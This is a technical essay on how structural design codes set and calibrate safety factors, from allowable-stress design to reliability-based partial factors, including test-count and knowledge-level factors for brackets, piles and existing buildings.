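| Live load | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 (0 if helpful) |
| Soil friction | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Soil cohesion, slopes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Soil cohesion, foundations | – | 1.7 | 1.75 | 1.4–1.6 |

Live load means people, furniture and other changing contents. The less predictable quantities have larger factors, but the values hardly changed in forty years. Code writers had chosen them so that new designs would have roughly the same safety margins as old ones. Vardanega and Bolton found that, for a simple pile in London clay, most codes are still equivalent to a single factor of about 2.5.

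The first Soviet factors also came from past practice. According to Perel'muter, their creators admitted that they lacked statistics, adjusted the results to match proven designs, and hoped for better data later. The European Concrete Committee, an international group of engineers, recommended partial factors in 1964, and Britain adopted them for concrete in 1972. The foreword to the British code says the code's values were based on current practice because the data were insufficient, and that separate factors would make the code easier to amend as engineers learned more about each load and material.

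So the first separate factors were based on no better measurements than the single factor they replaced. But they let engineers use a new measurement of snow, for example, to change the snow factor without changing the others. Nadolski and colleagues (2019) report that factors based on judgement and older methods often made safety uneven, leaving structures less reliable under wind and snow than under other loads.

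### Statistics behind the factors

In Britain and the United States, the new approach drew partly on aircraft design. An aeroplane with a building's safety margin would be too heavy to fly, so aircraft designers had to study how much loads and materials varied. After the Second World War, engineering societies in both countries set up committees on structural safety, each with at least one member from aircraft design. Galambos, in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), credits the committees' reports of 1955 and 1956 with prompting the later work.

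American concrete rules used separate factors by the 1970s. They required 90% of a beam's bending strength to exceed 1.4 times the dead load plus 1.7 times the live load. Code writers had again chosen these factors largely by judgement. In 1969 Allin Cornell proposed a code based on probability. His measure of safety, the reliability index, is the distance between expected strength and expected load, measured in standard deviations. It requires only averages and standard deviations, which are much easier to estimate than the probabilities of extreme events. Lind (1971) then showed how to choose partial factors that keep reliability nearly constant. Hungary had put partial factors into law two decades earlier.

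Galambos and his colleagues applied these ideas to steel as load and resistance factor design. Pinkham and Hansell, in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings* (1978), give the proposed check for a bar in tension:

0.9 × strength ≥ 1.1 × (1.1 × dead load + 1.4 × live load)

The 0.9 allows for variation in the steel and in the formula for its strength, and the 1.1 outside the brackets allows for errors in the structural analysis. The dead-load factor is less than 1 where weight holds a structure down, which addresses the problem in the Ferrybridge example.

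Pinkham and Hansell also measured the first fault. For simple beams designed under the existing steel rules, the index ranged from about 2.6 to 3.4 and tended to rise with the dead load. If errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale they used, those values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 200 and 1 in 3,000. They considered existing designs safe but "surprisingly variable".

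Load and resistance factor design also treats combinations of loads more realistically. The worst wind in 50 years is unlikely to come on the day an office is fullest. Allowable-stress codes typically dealt with this by raising the permitted stress by a third. The new method combines the maximum of one changing load with the usual level of the others. In offices, for example, the average live load was only 12 pounds per square foot, about a quarter of the load in the code.

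By the late 1970s the steel, concrete and timber committees risked each writing their own load rules, although most buildings combine materials. Ellingwood, Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor worked out common load factors in the summer of 1979, and the American load standard adopted them in 1982. The steel specification followed in 1986, then those for timber and concrete.

European countries had to reconcile several national traditions in the Eurocodes, and Perel'muter describes the result as a compromise. Some countries with limit-state codes feared that allowable-stress designs would formally break the new rules. Countries used to allowable stresses objected that their existing structures looked less economical when recalculated. Perel'muter expected a full probabilistic justification only in later editions.

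### Why the change was slow, and where the old method survives

Allowable-stress design was easy to use, and most of the buildings designed with it stood. Galambos observed that the American steel specification had drawn no serious and consistent complaints since 1921, so its risk of failure was presumably acceptable. Low stresses also limited bending, vibration and cracking, at least until stronger materials made lighter structures common after 1950.

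Switching to separate factors saved little material at first. Soviet engineers saved 3–10% in roof trusses, where most of the load is permanent, but crane beams stayed about the same and some factory columns became slightly heavier. The Soviet government could impose the change anyway, while Western code writers had to persuade engineers and didn't yet have the statistics to do so. Szalai and Lenkei conclude that the profession accepts such methods only under economic or political pressure. In the United States, pressure also came from investigations of Hurricane Camille in 1969, the San Fernando earthquake in 1971 and other failures, which exposed deficiencies in the codes.

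Some American standards, including those for welded steel water tanks and oil tanks, still use the old method, allowable-stress design. The specification for steel buildings offers both methods and now derives its allowable-stress safety factors from the newer one, load and resistance factor design. The two methods require the same strength when the live load is three times the dead load. With a dead load of 1 and a live load of 3, the newer method requires a strength of (1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3)/0.9 = 6.67. Dividing by the total load of 4 gives the old safety factor of 5/3. Allowable-stress design requires 7% more strength than the newer method when the two loads are equal, and 4% less when the live load is nine times the dead load.

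After Hungary had used partial factors for four decades, Szalai and Lenkei proposed a return to one overall factor. It would range from 1.28 to 2.35, depending on the scatter in loads and strengths and on the mix of loads. The engineer would then use judgement to adjust it for errors in the structural model and other uncertainties that statistics don't capture.

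## How the factors in a building code are calibrated

To calibrate separate factors, engineers need a measure of safety that works for any mix of loads and materials. Code committees use Cornell's reliability index, β.

### The reliability index

Let R be the strength of a structural member, such as a beam, and Q the total load on it. The coefficient of variation, V, is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. If R and Q are both lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, then to a good approximation

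β = ln( mean R / mean Q ) / √( V_R² + V_Q² )

The numerator is the average margin between strength and load on a logarithmic scale, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that margin. The member fails when the margin drops below zero, and zero is β standard deviations below the average. The calculated chance of failure is therefore 1 in 44 for β = 2, 1 in 740 for β = 3 and 1 in 32,000 for β = 4.

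The index requires a mean and a coefficient of variation for each load and strength. Ellingwood and his colleagues collected these for American buildings in their 1980 National Bureau of Standards report, Special Publication 577. They expressed each mean as a multiple of the nominal value, which is the figure the designer calculates or takes from the code:

| Quantity | Mean ÷ nominal | V |
|---|---|---|
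| Dead load | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Live load (maximum in 50 years) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bending strength of a steel beam | 1.07 | 0.13 |

The mean dead load is 5% above nominal because many engineers thought designers tend to underestimate it. The variation in beam strength comes from errors in the strength formula (coefficient of variation 0.06), the steel's yield stress (0.10) and the beam's dimensions (0.05). The combined coefficient of variation is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.13.

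The live-load figure depends more on judgement. Surveys of offices, combined with models of how occupancy changes over 50 years, typically gave a V of around 0.14. The team also allowed 0.20 for errors in those models and 0.05 for errors in the structural analysis. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives a total of 0.25, so almost two-thirds of the variance comes from an estimate of the error in the occupancy models.

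### One factor on two roofs

Suppose steel beams support two roof terraces. Each roof has a nominal dead load of 100 units. The nominal live load is 25 units on the heavy roof and 300 on the light one. (The roof is "light" relative to what it carries.)

With a single factor of 1.67, the heavy roof needs a nominal strength of 1.67 × 125 = 209, so its mean strength is 223. The mean load is 105 + 25 = 130, with a standard deviation of √(10.5² + 6.25²) = 12.2, so V_Q is 0.094. The index is then 0.5413/0.1604 = 3.37. The same steps give 2.49 for the light roof, where the live load raises V_Q to 0.187.

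The table compares this with separate factors of 1.2 on dead load and 1.6 on live load, and a resistance factor of 0.85, the fraction of the nominal strength that the designer may count on:

| | Heavy roof | Light roof |
|---|---|---|
| Live load ÷ dead load | 0.25 | 3 |
| **Single factor of 1.67:** required strength | 209 | 668 |
| Reliability index | 3.37 | 2.49 |
| Calculated chance of failure | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 160 |
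| **Separate factors:** required strength | 188 | 706 |
| Reliability index | 2.73 | 2.74 |
| Calculated chance of failure | 1 in 320 | 1 in 320 |

Under the single factor, the light roof is 17 times as likely to fail as the heavy one. The separate factors remove this difference by reducing the heavy roof's strength by 10% and increasing the light roof's by 6%. This deliberately makes the heavy roof less safe, because it had more strength than it needed to match the rest.

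The near-perfect match between these two roofs is partly luck. For roofs between them, the index peaks at about 2.93, where the live load is three-quarters of the dead load. A range of 2.73 to 2.93 is still much narrower than 2.49 to 3.37.

### From a target to a factor

A committee has to start from a target β and work back to the factors that achieve it. To do this, it finds the design point, which is the most likely combination of loads and strength at which the member is just about to fail.

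If the strength, the dead load and the live load are independent and normally distributed, and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the combinations in which strength equals total load form a flat surface. β is the shortest distance from the means to that surface, and the design point is the closest point on it.

To reach it, each quantity moves α × β standard deviations from its mean. The sensitivity α is that quantity's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the whole margin, strength minus load. The squares of the sensitivities add up to one. Dividing the value at the design point by the nominal value gives the factor:

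load factor = (mean ÷ nominal) × (1 + αβV)

resistance factor = (mean ÷ nominal) × (1 − αβV)

For a target of β = 3, the two roofs give these results:

| | Heavy roof: α | Heavy roof: factor | Light roof: α | Light roof: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead load | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Live load | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| Strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On the light roof, for example, the live-load factor is 1.00 × (1 + 0.59 × 3 × 0.25) = 1.44. On the heavy roof it is only 1.15, although the live load is just as variable relative to its mean. If the heavy roof failed, the most likely cause would be weak steel, because even an extreme crowd adds little to the total load. The right factor for a load therefore depends on what else the structure carries, and a code that uses one live-load factor for all roofs can only approximate it.

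The National Bureau of Standards team replaced each non-normal distribution with a normal one that matched it at the design point, found the new design point, and repeated this until the result stopped changing. Earlier methods worked from the means, and their results could depend on how the engineer formulated the problem. For one steel beam, comparing bending strength with load gave β = 3.97, while comparing yield stress with the stress in the beam gave 4.28, an almost fourfold difference in the calculated probability of failure. Working at the design point gives 5.14 for both formulations.

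### Setting the American load factors

The team began by calculating β for members that complied with the codes of the late 1970s. These are typical results:

| Member | Main loads | β |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | dead and live | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | dead and snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam, bending | dead and live | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam, bending | dead and snow | 3.1 |
| Concrete beam, shear (minimum reinforcement) | dead and live | 2.0 |
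| Brick wall, inspected during construction | dead and live | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, not inspected | dead and live | 4.7 |
| Steel beam, Boston | earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | earthquake | 1.5 |

β was about 2 where wind was the main load. From these results the team chose target β values of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for those with earthquakes. These targets correspond to chances of failure in 50 years of 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25.

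The targets came from accepted practice, not from a decision about how much risk people should bear. Buildings seemed to withstand wind and earthquakes better than the calculations implied, possibly because walls and cladding share the load with the frame, which the calculations left out. The team left the profession to choose among four responses: show that the wind and earthquake calculations were too pessimistic, show that buildings were stronger than necessary under gravity loads, justify the lower targets for wind and earthquakes, or raise those targets.

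This approach avoids sudden changes to designs that have worked, but it also preserves old habits. Calibration can make reliability more even around the old average without showing whether that average was too high or too low.

Next the team looked for the factors that came closest to the targets. For each ratio of live to dead load, it used the design point to calculate the exact strength required, and compared this with the strength that a fixed set of factors would require. It then chose the factors that minimized

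Σ p × (exact required strength − strength required by the fixed factors)²

The weight p reflects how common each load ratio is. For steel beams, the team gave 35% of the weight to a live load twice the dead load. For concrete beams, which are heavier, it gave 45% to a live load half the dead load. These weights were the team's best estimates, based on little data. Changing the range of load ratios affected the result much more than changing the weights within the range.

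The best dead-load factor was about 1.1, but the team set it at 1.2 because it doubted engineers would accept a factor that low. With that factor fixed, the best match for steel beams was a live-load factor of 2.10 and a resistance factor of 0.96. For one grade of reinforced concrete, the best match was 1.83 and 0.87, respectively. The best values also differed for snow loads.

### Fewer factors than the mathematics would favour

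The team compared its problem to multiple regression, because a code with more independent factors can come closer to the target in every situation, but it still chose a small set. A factor of 1.6 applies to both live load and snow, whatever the material, and each material's committee sets its own resistance factors. If load factors also varied by material, a designer would have to calculate the same floor load several times in a building of mixed materials.

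The method for combining loads was also chosen for its simplicity. With dead, live, wind and snow loads, the American format required checking four combinations, while the Canadian format could require 14 and a European format from that period 32.

We calculate that the best resistance factor for steel beams is 0.78 with the common load factors, instead of 0.96. A beam whose live load is twice its dead load needs the same strength under both sets of factors, because the fit gave this ratio the most weight. The common factors require 9% more strength when the live load is half the dead load, and 3% less when it is five times the dead load.

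Wind required a larger compromise. Where wind opposes the dead load, as it did at Ferrybridge, a wind factor of 1.5 would have met the target of 2.5 used for other wind combinations. The team lowered the target to 2.0 and kept the factor at 1.3, partly so that wind would have one factor throughout the code.

The simple set still made reliability more even. In the team's examples of steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones, with a resistance factor of 0.85. The new rules required a typical roof beam to be only about 4% stronger and allowed a typical floor beam to be 4% weaker.

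The material committees could then adjust the target reliability for the consequences of failure. The team's examples used a target of 3.0 for concrete beams in bending, which usually give some warning before they fail, and 3.5 for shear, which can cause sudden failure. The target was 4.5 for many bolts and welds. A committee could meet these targets by changing the resistance factor and keeping the load factors the same.

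### What the failure probabilities mean

The index of 7.4 for an inspected brick wall implies a chance of failure of about one in 15 trillion. Nobody could confirm that figure by counting failed walls. The calculation extends a bell curve far beyond any test data and covers only the kinds of error that someone included in it.

The National Bureau of Standards team therefore called its probabilities "notional". They are useful for comparing designs, provided every design goes through the same calculation with consistent statistics, but they don't predict how often buildings will collapse.

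The table shows how much β for the two roofs changes with the assumed distributions. Each row uses a different set of distributions with the same means and standard deviations. The middle row uses the team's distributions, including a Gumbel distribution for live load, which makes very high loads more likely than a normal distribution does.

| Distributions | Single factor: heavy / light | Separate factors: heavy / light |
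|---|---|---|
| Lognormal strength and total load | 3.37 / 2.49 | 2.73 / 2.74 |
| Lognormal strength, normal dead load, Gumbel live load | 3.44 / 2.42 | 2.78 / 2.62 |
| All normal | 2.96 / 2.58 | 2.47 / 2.82 |

For the heavy roof under the single factor, the calculated chance of failure ranges from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 660, depending only on the distributions. In the first two rows, separate factors bring the roofs' chances of failure much closer together. In the last row they barely narrow the gap, and the heavy roof becomes the less safe of the two. The case for these particular factors therefore depends on the shape of the distributions as well as their spread, and the shape is harder to establish from limited data.

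Targets from different codes are also hard to compare, because a target only has a definite meaning together with the statistical models behind it, and the Eurocodes and the American code use different models. The Eurocodes set a target of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which is a nominal failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The nominal probability for the American target of 3.0 for gravity loads is 19 times as high, but that ratio doesn't reliably measure the difference in safety.

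Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019) point out in *Calibrating Partial Factors* that none of these targets includes human error. If a contractor leaves out reinforcement or a designer misreads a drawing, the distributions of load and strength don't cover the resulting failure. Raising β from 3.0 to 3.5 cuts the calculated probability of failure to about a sixth, but it might hardly affect failures caused by such errors.

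### Recalibrating the Eurocodes

Many factors in the Eurocodes came from expert judgement and earlier codes, and the original explanations are often missing. One example is the factor of 1.5 by which designers divide concrete strength. It applies to most formulas for concrete, both for failures that engineers understand well and for those they can predict only roughly.

*Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang, 2022) checked this factor for shear in concrete beams and slabs without shear reinforcement by comparing the Eurocode formula with a large database of laboratory tests. On average, the tested members were about 14% stronger than the formula predicted, but the ratio of actual to predicted strength had a coefficient of variation of 0.24.

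Slobbe and colleagues then took thousands of possible designs, calculated the largest load the code would allow for each, and computed β under that load. They adjusted the factor until the β values were as close as possible to the target. The best value was 1.8, so the factor in use was about 20% too low. This result holds only if the laboratory tests represent real structures. They could not fully explain the discrepancy because they didn't know what allowance the original formula included for its own errors.

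A more accurate formula needs a smaller margin. The shear formula in the 2010 Model Code, an international guide for concrete design, had a coefficient of variation of 0.19. Slobbe and colleagues found that, for the same target reliability, it allowed designers to count on 13% more strength on average. Errors in the formula usually accounted for over 90% of the uncertainty in strength, far more than variation in the concrete or the dimensions, so stricter control of the concrete would have gained little.

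The study also tested a common shortcut in the Eurocodes, which assume sensitivities of 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load instead of calculating them for each design. These values were far off for most of the designs, especially where changing loads dominated. For the heavy roof above, the calculated sensitivities are 0.92 for strength and 0.39 for the total load.

Some choices made less difference. Slobbe and colleagues tried a rule that penalizes a shortfall in β of 0.5 more than four times as heavily as an excess of 0.5, and the best factor rose by less than 4%. Calibrating for traffic loads alone gave a factor of 1.59, and calibrating for the other loads gave 1.42. They considered these close enough to the overall value of 1.53 to keep one factor. (These figures are lower than 1.8 because this version of the formula includes a separate allowance for its own error.)

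Even so, they said all such calibrations, including their own, would remain "somewhat arbitrary" until engineers agreed on the statistical models. Leaving out one allowance for errors in calculating the load's effect, as some earlier studies had, lowered the factor from 1.53 to 1.42. They also reused the American team's 1980 weights for how common each load ratio is, although those were mostly guesses.

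The Eurocodes apply the same load factor, 1.5, to wind, snow and the live load on floors. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) reports the reliability index β for 810 design situations, covering nine combinations of material and type of failure. Under the simplest of the three rules for combining loads, the average β was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5.

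Köhler and colleagues then gave each of these loads its own factor and fitted the whole set to the target:

| Load | Current factor | Fitted factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Live load on floors | 1.5 | 1.60 |

The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Adding two factors and improving the values of the others removed about half of the spread, which supports the American team's comparison with regression. Most of the remaining spread came from differences between materials, which these load factors could not address.

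Köhler and colleagues note that nobody has reported higher failure rates in the roughly 20 years that countries have used the current rules. They consider the present level of safety acceptable and see waste as the main drawback of uneven reliability, because a structure with a reliability index of 4.5 contains material that would do more good elsewhere. Their fitted factors are preliminary and depend on the assumed statistics.

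Nadolski and colleagues likewise found that steel structures fell short of the Eurocode target and that wind, snow and floor loads needed different factors. They also considered a factor that rises with the variable load's share of the total load. Such a factor is closer to the design-point formula, which gave live-load factors of 1.15 for the heavy roof and 1.44 for the light one. An old Hungarian code varied its snow factor in a similar way, from 1.40 to 1.75.

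Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, recommend smaller changes, lowering the factor for the weight of materials that vary little and slightly raising those for wind and snow. Neither change would require new factors for the materials.

Countries can also set some Eurocode values, which makes reliability more uneven. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that reliability matched the target for the most common kinds of floor load, but that some national choices lowered it below the target. This happened with steel, timber and composite members, mainly under floor loads for places where people gather.

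Work on the second generation of the Eurocodes has begun to supply the common basis that Slobbe and colleagues wanted. The JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) collects statistical models for loads, materials and calculation errors, and gives background for calibrating codes. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) proposes a method for setting the load factors, but describes the discussion of target reliability as still under way.

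### Factors for classes of load and material

In all these codes, each partial factor applies to a whole class, such as snow load or the strength of steel beams. The nominal values account for most of the differences between individual structures. A designer in a snowy region starts from a higher snow load but multiplies it by the same factor as a designer elsewhere. For earthquakes, the American team found that Boston and Los Angeles needed different factors, and combined the two cities' data to get a single factor.

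Classes are practical because engineers can collect statistics on steel beams in general, while a particular beam has no record of failures they could use to estimate its own margin. But a class may contain very different cases. The Eurocode's concrete factor covered both reliable and unreliable formulas, and its factor for changing loads covered both snow and office furniture. Splitting a class helps when its members differ in a known way and engineers have enough data on each part.

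Partial factors therefore lie between one blanket factor and a separate margin for every structure. Codes also allow some adjustment for individual structures. Certain factors change with the amount of testing, and the Eurocodes let engineers calculate a particular structure's reliability directly. According to Nadolski and colleagues, engineers often do this when they have very little or very detailed information about a structure, or when its failure would be especially serious. The method requires too much data and expertise for ordinary practice.

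## Structural factors that depend on how much has been measured

A code's factor for steel beams is the same whether the engineer has tested thirty of them or none. For new products, foundations and old buildings, engineers often have only a few measurements and no large class of similar cases to rely on, so the codes make the margin depend on how much has been measured. Two identical piles can have different factors because engineers know more about the ground under one of them. These rules are the closest thing in structural engineering to a separate margin for each answer in reward optimization.

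### Strength from a handful of tests

Suppose a manufacturer has designed a new steel bracket and wants to know what strength designers may assume. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the standard on which the other Eurocodes rest, gives a procedure in its Annex D. The manufacturer loads n brackets until they break, then calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the results. The characteristic strength, which only 5% of brackets should fall below, is

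m − k · s

With unlimited tests, k would be 1.64. With fewer tests it is larger:

| Number of tests | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k, scatter known beforehand | 2.31 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| k, scatter estimated from the tests | – | 3.37 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 1.73 | 1.64 |

The first row is 1.64 × √(1 + 1/n), where 1/n allows for error in the mean. The second row uses Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, because the standard deviation is also an estimate. For three tests, 1.64 becomes 2.92, and 2.92 × √(4/3) is 3.37. With fewer than three tests and no earlier knowledge of the scatter, the table gives no value.

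Let the mean be 100 kilonewtons and the standard deviation 10, however many brackets the manufacturer tests. Designers divide the characteristic strength by a partial factor, here 1.25, to get the design strength:

| Number of tests | Scatter known | Scatter estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| 30 | 66.6 | 66.2 |

If the scatter is unknown, increasing the number of tests from three to ten raises the design strength by 22%, and increasing it to thirty adds only 2% more. But three tests already give a design strength within 3% of the thirty-test value if the scatter is known. BSI therefore often prefers the "known" row with a cautious upper estimate of the scatter. A manufacturer who assumed a standard deviation of 15 from experience with similar brackets could claim a design strength of 57.3 after three tests, more than the 53.0 in the table. The engineer has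 to judge which earlier products count as similar.

When the scatter is unknown, the engineer must also assume that it is at least 10% of the mean, even if all three brackets broke at nearly the same load, because a few results can agree by chance. If strengths are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three tests will be less than half the true value about 22% of the time.

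Annex D also has a table for calculating the design strength directly, without a partial factor, as the value that only about one bracket in a thousand would fall below. For unknown scatter, k is 3.44 with 30 tests, 4.51 with 10 and 11.40 with 4, which gives design strengths of 65.6, 54.9 and −14 in the example. A negative strength is impossible, and a lognormal distribution would give about 32 instead, but four tests provide almost no information about the weakest bracket in a thousand. The standard generally recommends the first method, in which the partial factor reflects experience from other structures.

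Engineers can also use a single new test if many earlier tests have confirmed a strength formula and the scatter in those tests was at most 11%. They can then take 70% of the new result as the characteristic strength. With two or three new results, they can take 80% of the mean, provided that no result differs from that mean by more than 10%.

Anyone with the test results can check the manufacturer's figure in a few minutes, because the rule is a short table and a subtraction.

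### Piles and the ground around them

A pile is a column driven or cast into the ground to support a structure. Its strength depends mostly on natural soil, which can change within a few metres. Engineers often test the soil by pushing a cone into it and recording the resistance at each depth. They use each set of readings to calculate how much load a pile would carry at that spot.

The second generation of Eurocode 7, the European standard for foundations, sets the margin by the number of profiles. Szilvágyi, in *Advancing Pile Foundation Design* (2026), explains the rule, which EU countries must adopt by October 2027. Engineers divide the mean of the calculated strengths by one factor and the lowest by another, and use the smaller result:

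| Number of profiles | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on the mean | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Factor on the lowest | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

For example, three profiles give strengths of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 meganewtons. The mean gives 2.0/1.33 = 1.50 and the lowest gives 1.8/1.23 = 1.46, so the engineer uses the smaller result, 1.46. Ten profiles with the same mean and the same lowest value would allow 1.60.

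More profiles lower the factor only if their calculated strengths are similar. The factors on the mean apply when the coefficient of variation of these strengths is at most 12%. Otherwise the engineer has to divide the profiles into more uniform groups, each with fewer profiles. Ten profiles split into two groups of five would have a factor of 1.29 instead of 1.25. Szilvágyi points out that the designer chooses the groups, which leaves some room for judgement. EN 1990 is more lenient about groups of tests on structural members. It lets engineers keep the multiplier for the total number of tests, since the groups might otherwise be too small to use.

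The factor also depends on the distance between profiles. The table is for profiles about 30 metres apart. If the average spacing is 15 metres, the part of the factor above 1 is halved, so 1.25 becomes about 1.13. At 60 metres the same formula would give 1.50. It is unclear from the wording whether engineers should apply the formula beyond 30 metres, and Szilvágyi thinks the resulting penalty is probably unintended. Belgium's version of the rule uses the density of tests directly. According to Fine Software's *Correlation Coefficients for Evaluating of Bearing Capacity of Piles from CPTs*, the factor on the mean for a group of one to three piles is 1.25 with one test per 10 square metres and 1.40 with one per 1,000.

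A separate factor depends on the kind of evidence. Moormann and Burlon, in *Eurocode 7* (2024), list these values, by which engineers also divide the strength:

| Basis for the pile's strength | Factor |
|---|---|
| Static load test on a pile | 1.0 |
| Calculation from cone profiles | 1.1 |
| Calculation from soil properties, with piles tested to failure | 1.15 |
| The same, with extensive comparable experience but no tests on the site | 1.3 |
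| The same, with piles tested only for ordinary service | 1.35 |
| The same, with no load tests and limited experience | 1.55 |
| Formula based on driving the pile, coarse soil | 1.8 |
| Formula based on driving the pile, fine soil | not permitted |

Tests to failure allow a much lower safety factor than tests at ordinary service loads, which don't show the pile's full strength. In fine soils such as clay, no safety factor is large enough to make the driving formula acceptable.

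American bridge engineers use a similar scale, but they multiply the calculated strength by a resistance factor below 1. In the national specification from AASHTO, the state highway officials' association, the factor is 0.80 if engineers load-test at least one pile for each type of ground on the site and also measure how some of the other piles respond to hammer blows. It is 0.40 if they rely on a common driving formula without such tests. A pile with the same calculated strength can therefore carry twice the load after testing. *Resistance Factors*, from Texas's transport department (TxDOT), likewise notes that load tests and dynamic tests can raise the factor more than hammer formulas alone.

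### Levels of understanding

Some evidence is hard to count, such as old drawings, neighbouring projects or a long record with a particular soil. CSA Group's *Canadian Highway Bridge Design Code* (2025) accounts for it by grading the engineer's understanding of the site and of the calculation model as low, typical or high. The code combines a resistance factor for this uncertainty with a consequence factor for the importance of the structure. CSA Group wrote that the 2014 edition, which introduced the consequence factor, used a resistance factor "whose value slides" with understanding.

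In that edition, the resistance factor for a pile in compression was 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45 if engineers only calculated its strength, and 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70 if they confirmed it with a static load test. Better understanding therefore raised the factor more when engineers had also tested a pile. Because consequences have a separate factor, engineers can make an important bridge safer without understating what they know. However, someone must decide whether understanding is "typical" or "high", and that person may want a cheaper foundation.

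Old buildings raise the same problem, because drawings go missing and builders depart from them. Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquakes, defines three knowledge levels for assessing an existing building. For these levels, it recommends checking the reinforcement or connections in at least 20%, 50% or 80% of each type of main structural element, and taking at least one, two or three material samples per floor. The engineer then divides the mean measured strength by a confidence factor of 1.35, 1.20 or 1.00, respectively. If concrete samples average 27 newtons per square millimetre, the engineer can assume a strength of 20, 22.5 or 27.

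Seismosoft's *Knowledge Level (Eurocodes)* describes the lowest level as one where detailed construction drawings are unavailable. The engineer reconstructs the likely details from the practice of the time, assumes material strengths that were standard then, and confirms both with limited inspections and tests in the most critical elements. The engineer must then use the simpler, linear methods of analysis. Limited knowledge therefore restricts the choice of method as well as increasing the margin. The American standard for existing buildings, ASCE 41, multiplies strength by a knowledge factor between 0.75 and 1.

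Under all these rules, engineers who measure little have to accept a larger margin or cannot use the method, so those who want a lighter foundation or a cheaper repair have to produce evidence to justify it.

The steps are coarse, though. The confidence factor in Eurocode 8 depends on how many samples engineers took, and ignores how much the results varied. Jacinto, Santos and Neves (2020), in *Calibration of partial safety factors using FORM*, propose adjusting each factor to the measured uncertainty of an existing structure. For a normally distributed permanent load, with a target β of 3.8 and the Eurocodes' standard sensitivity of 0.7, their formula for the load factor is

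1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × V

If measuring a bridge's dimensions and materials reduces the coefficient of variation V of its weight from 0.10 to 0.05, the factor falls from 1.27 to 1.13. Both figures leave out errors in the structural model, so they aren't directly comparable with the factors in the Eurocodes. Adjusting the factor in this way comes closer to setting a margin for each case, but the engineer now needs a probability distribution as well as a table, and the choice of distribution matters more when V is large.

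### The cost of an uninspected wall

The National Bureau of Standards team behind the American load factors of 1980 estimated how much a brick wall's reliability depends on inspection. If nobody inspected the bricklaying, the wall's reliability index, β, fell from 7.4 to 4.7. That makes the calculated chance of failure about 20 million times as high, at 1 in 770,000.

The team assumed that uninspected walls have only about 60% of the mean strength of inspected ones, and that the coefficient of variation rises from 0.18 to 0.21. With the simple formula for β and a coefficient of variation of 0.1 for the load, the lower mean alone would reduce β from 7.4 to 4.9, while the extra scatter alone would reduce it only to 6.6. Engineers would have to halve the load they allow on the uninspected wall to bring its β back to 7.4.

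Even so, the uninspected wall had a higher calculated reliability than a typical steel beam, which had a β of about 2.5. The rules for masonry were so cautious that test walls mostly failed at four to eight times the allowable load. This uncalibrated margin was large enough to cover a 40% loss of strength that nobody had checked for.

A calibrated margin might not have done so. Suppose the code had allowed higher loads on brick walls until an inspected wall had a β of 3, the usual target for such loads. By the same formula, an uninspected wall built to that rule would have a β of about 0.5, and its calculated chance of failure would be about 3 in 10. **The more closely engineers fit a margin to measured strength, the more they depend on someone checking that the structure matches the measurements.**

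Laboratory walls had a coefficient of variation of about 0.14, and the team needed an additional allowance for conditions on a building site. It used values from a study of concrete, 0.11 for average curing and 0.15 for poor curing, until better data on brickwork became available.

### Errors that more tests don't reveal

The multipliers in EN 1990 correct for having few tests, but not for an error that every test shares or that no test could detect. Suppose a formula that predicts a beam's strength from the strength of concrete samples always overestimates it by 15%. If the samples had the same mean and scatter as the brackets, testing 30 of them instead of 10 would raise the characteristic strength by 2%, but the 15% error would remain.

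Jacinto and colleagues therefore treat model error as a separate variable, the ratio of true strength to calculated strength. Its mean measures the formula's bias, and its standard deviation measures the formula's precision. Engineers can estimate both only by breaking whole members and comparing the results with the formula. The procedure for this in Annex D fits a line through the origin to the measured and calculated strengths, uses the slope to correct the formula, and calculates the remaining scatter. If there is a systematic deviation, engineers should look for its cause in the tests or the formula.

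Tests of whole members can still all have the same flaw. A test might last an hour, while the building has to stand for decades, and specimens are often smaller than real members. BSI treats results as valid only for the specifications and loads tested. For other conditions, engineers need earlier tests or theory.

The same problem arises when the evidence comes from somewhere else. Caltrans, California's transport department, had a database of load tests on 79 drilled shafts (piles cast in drilled holes) for calibrating its resistance factors. Of these shafts, 41 were in Mississippi, 30 in Louisiana and only 2 in California. By the standards of the tables above, 79 is plenty, but those standards apply only when the tests come from the population the engineer is designing for.

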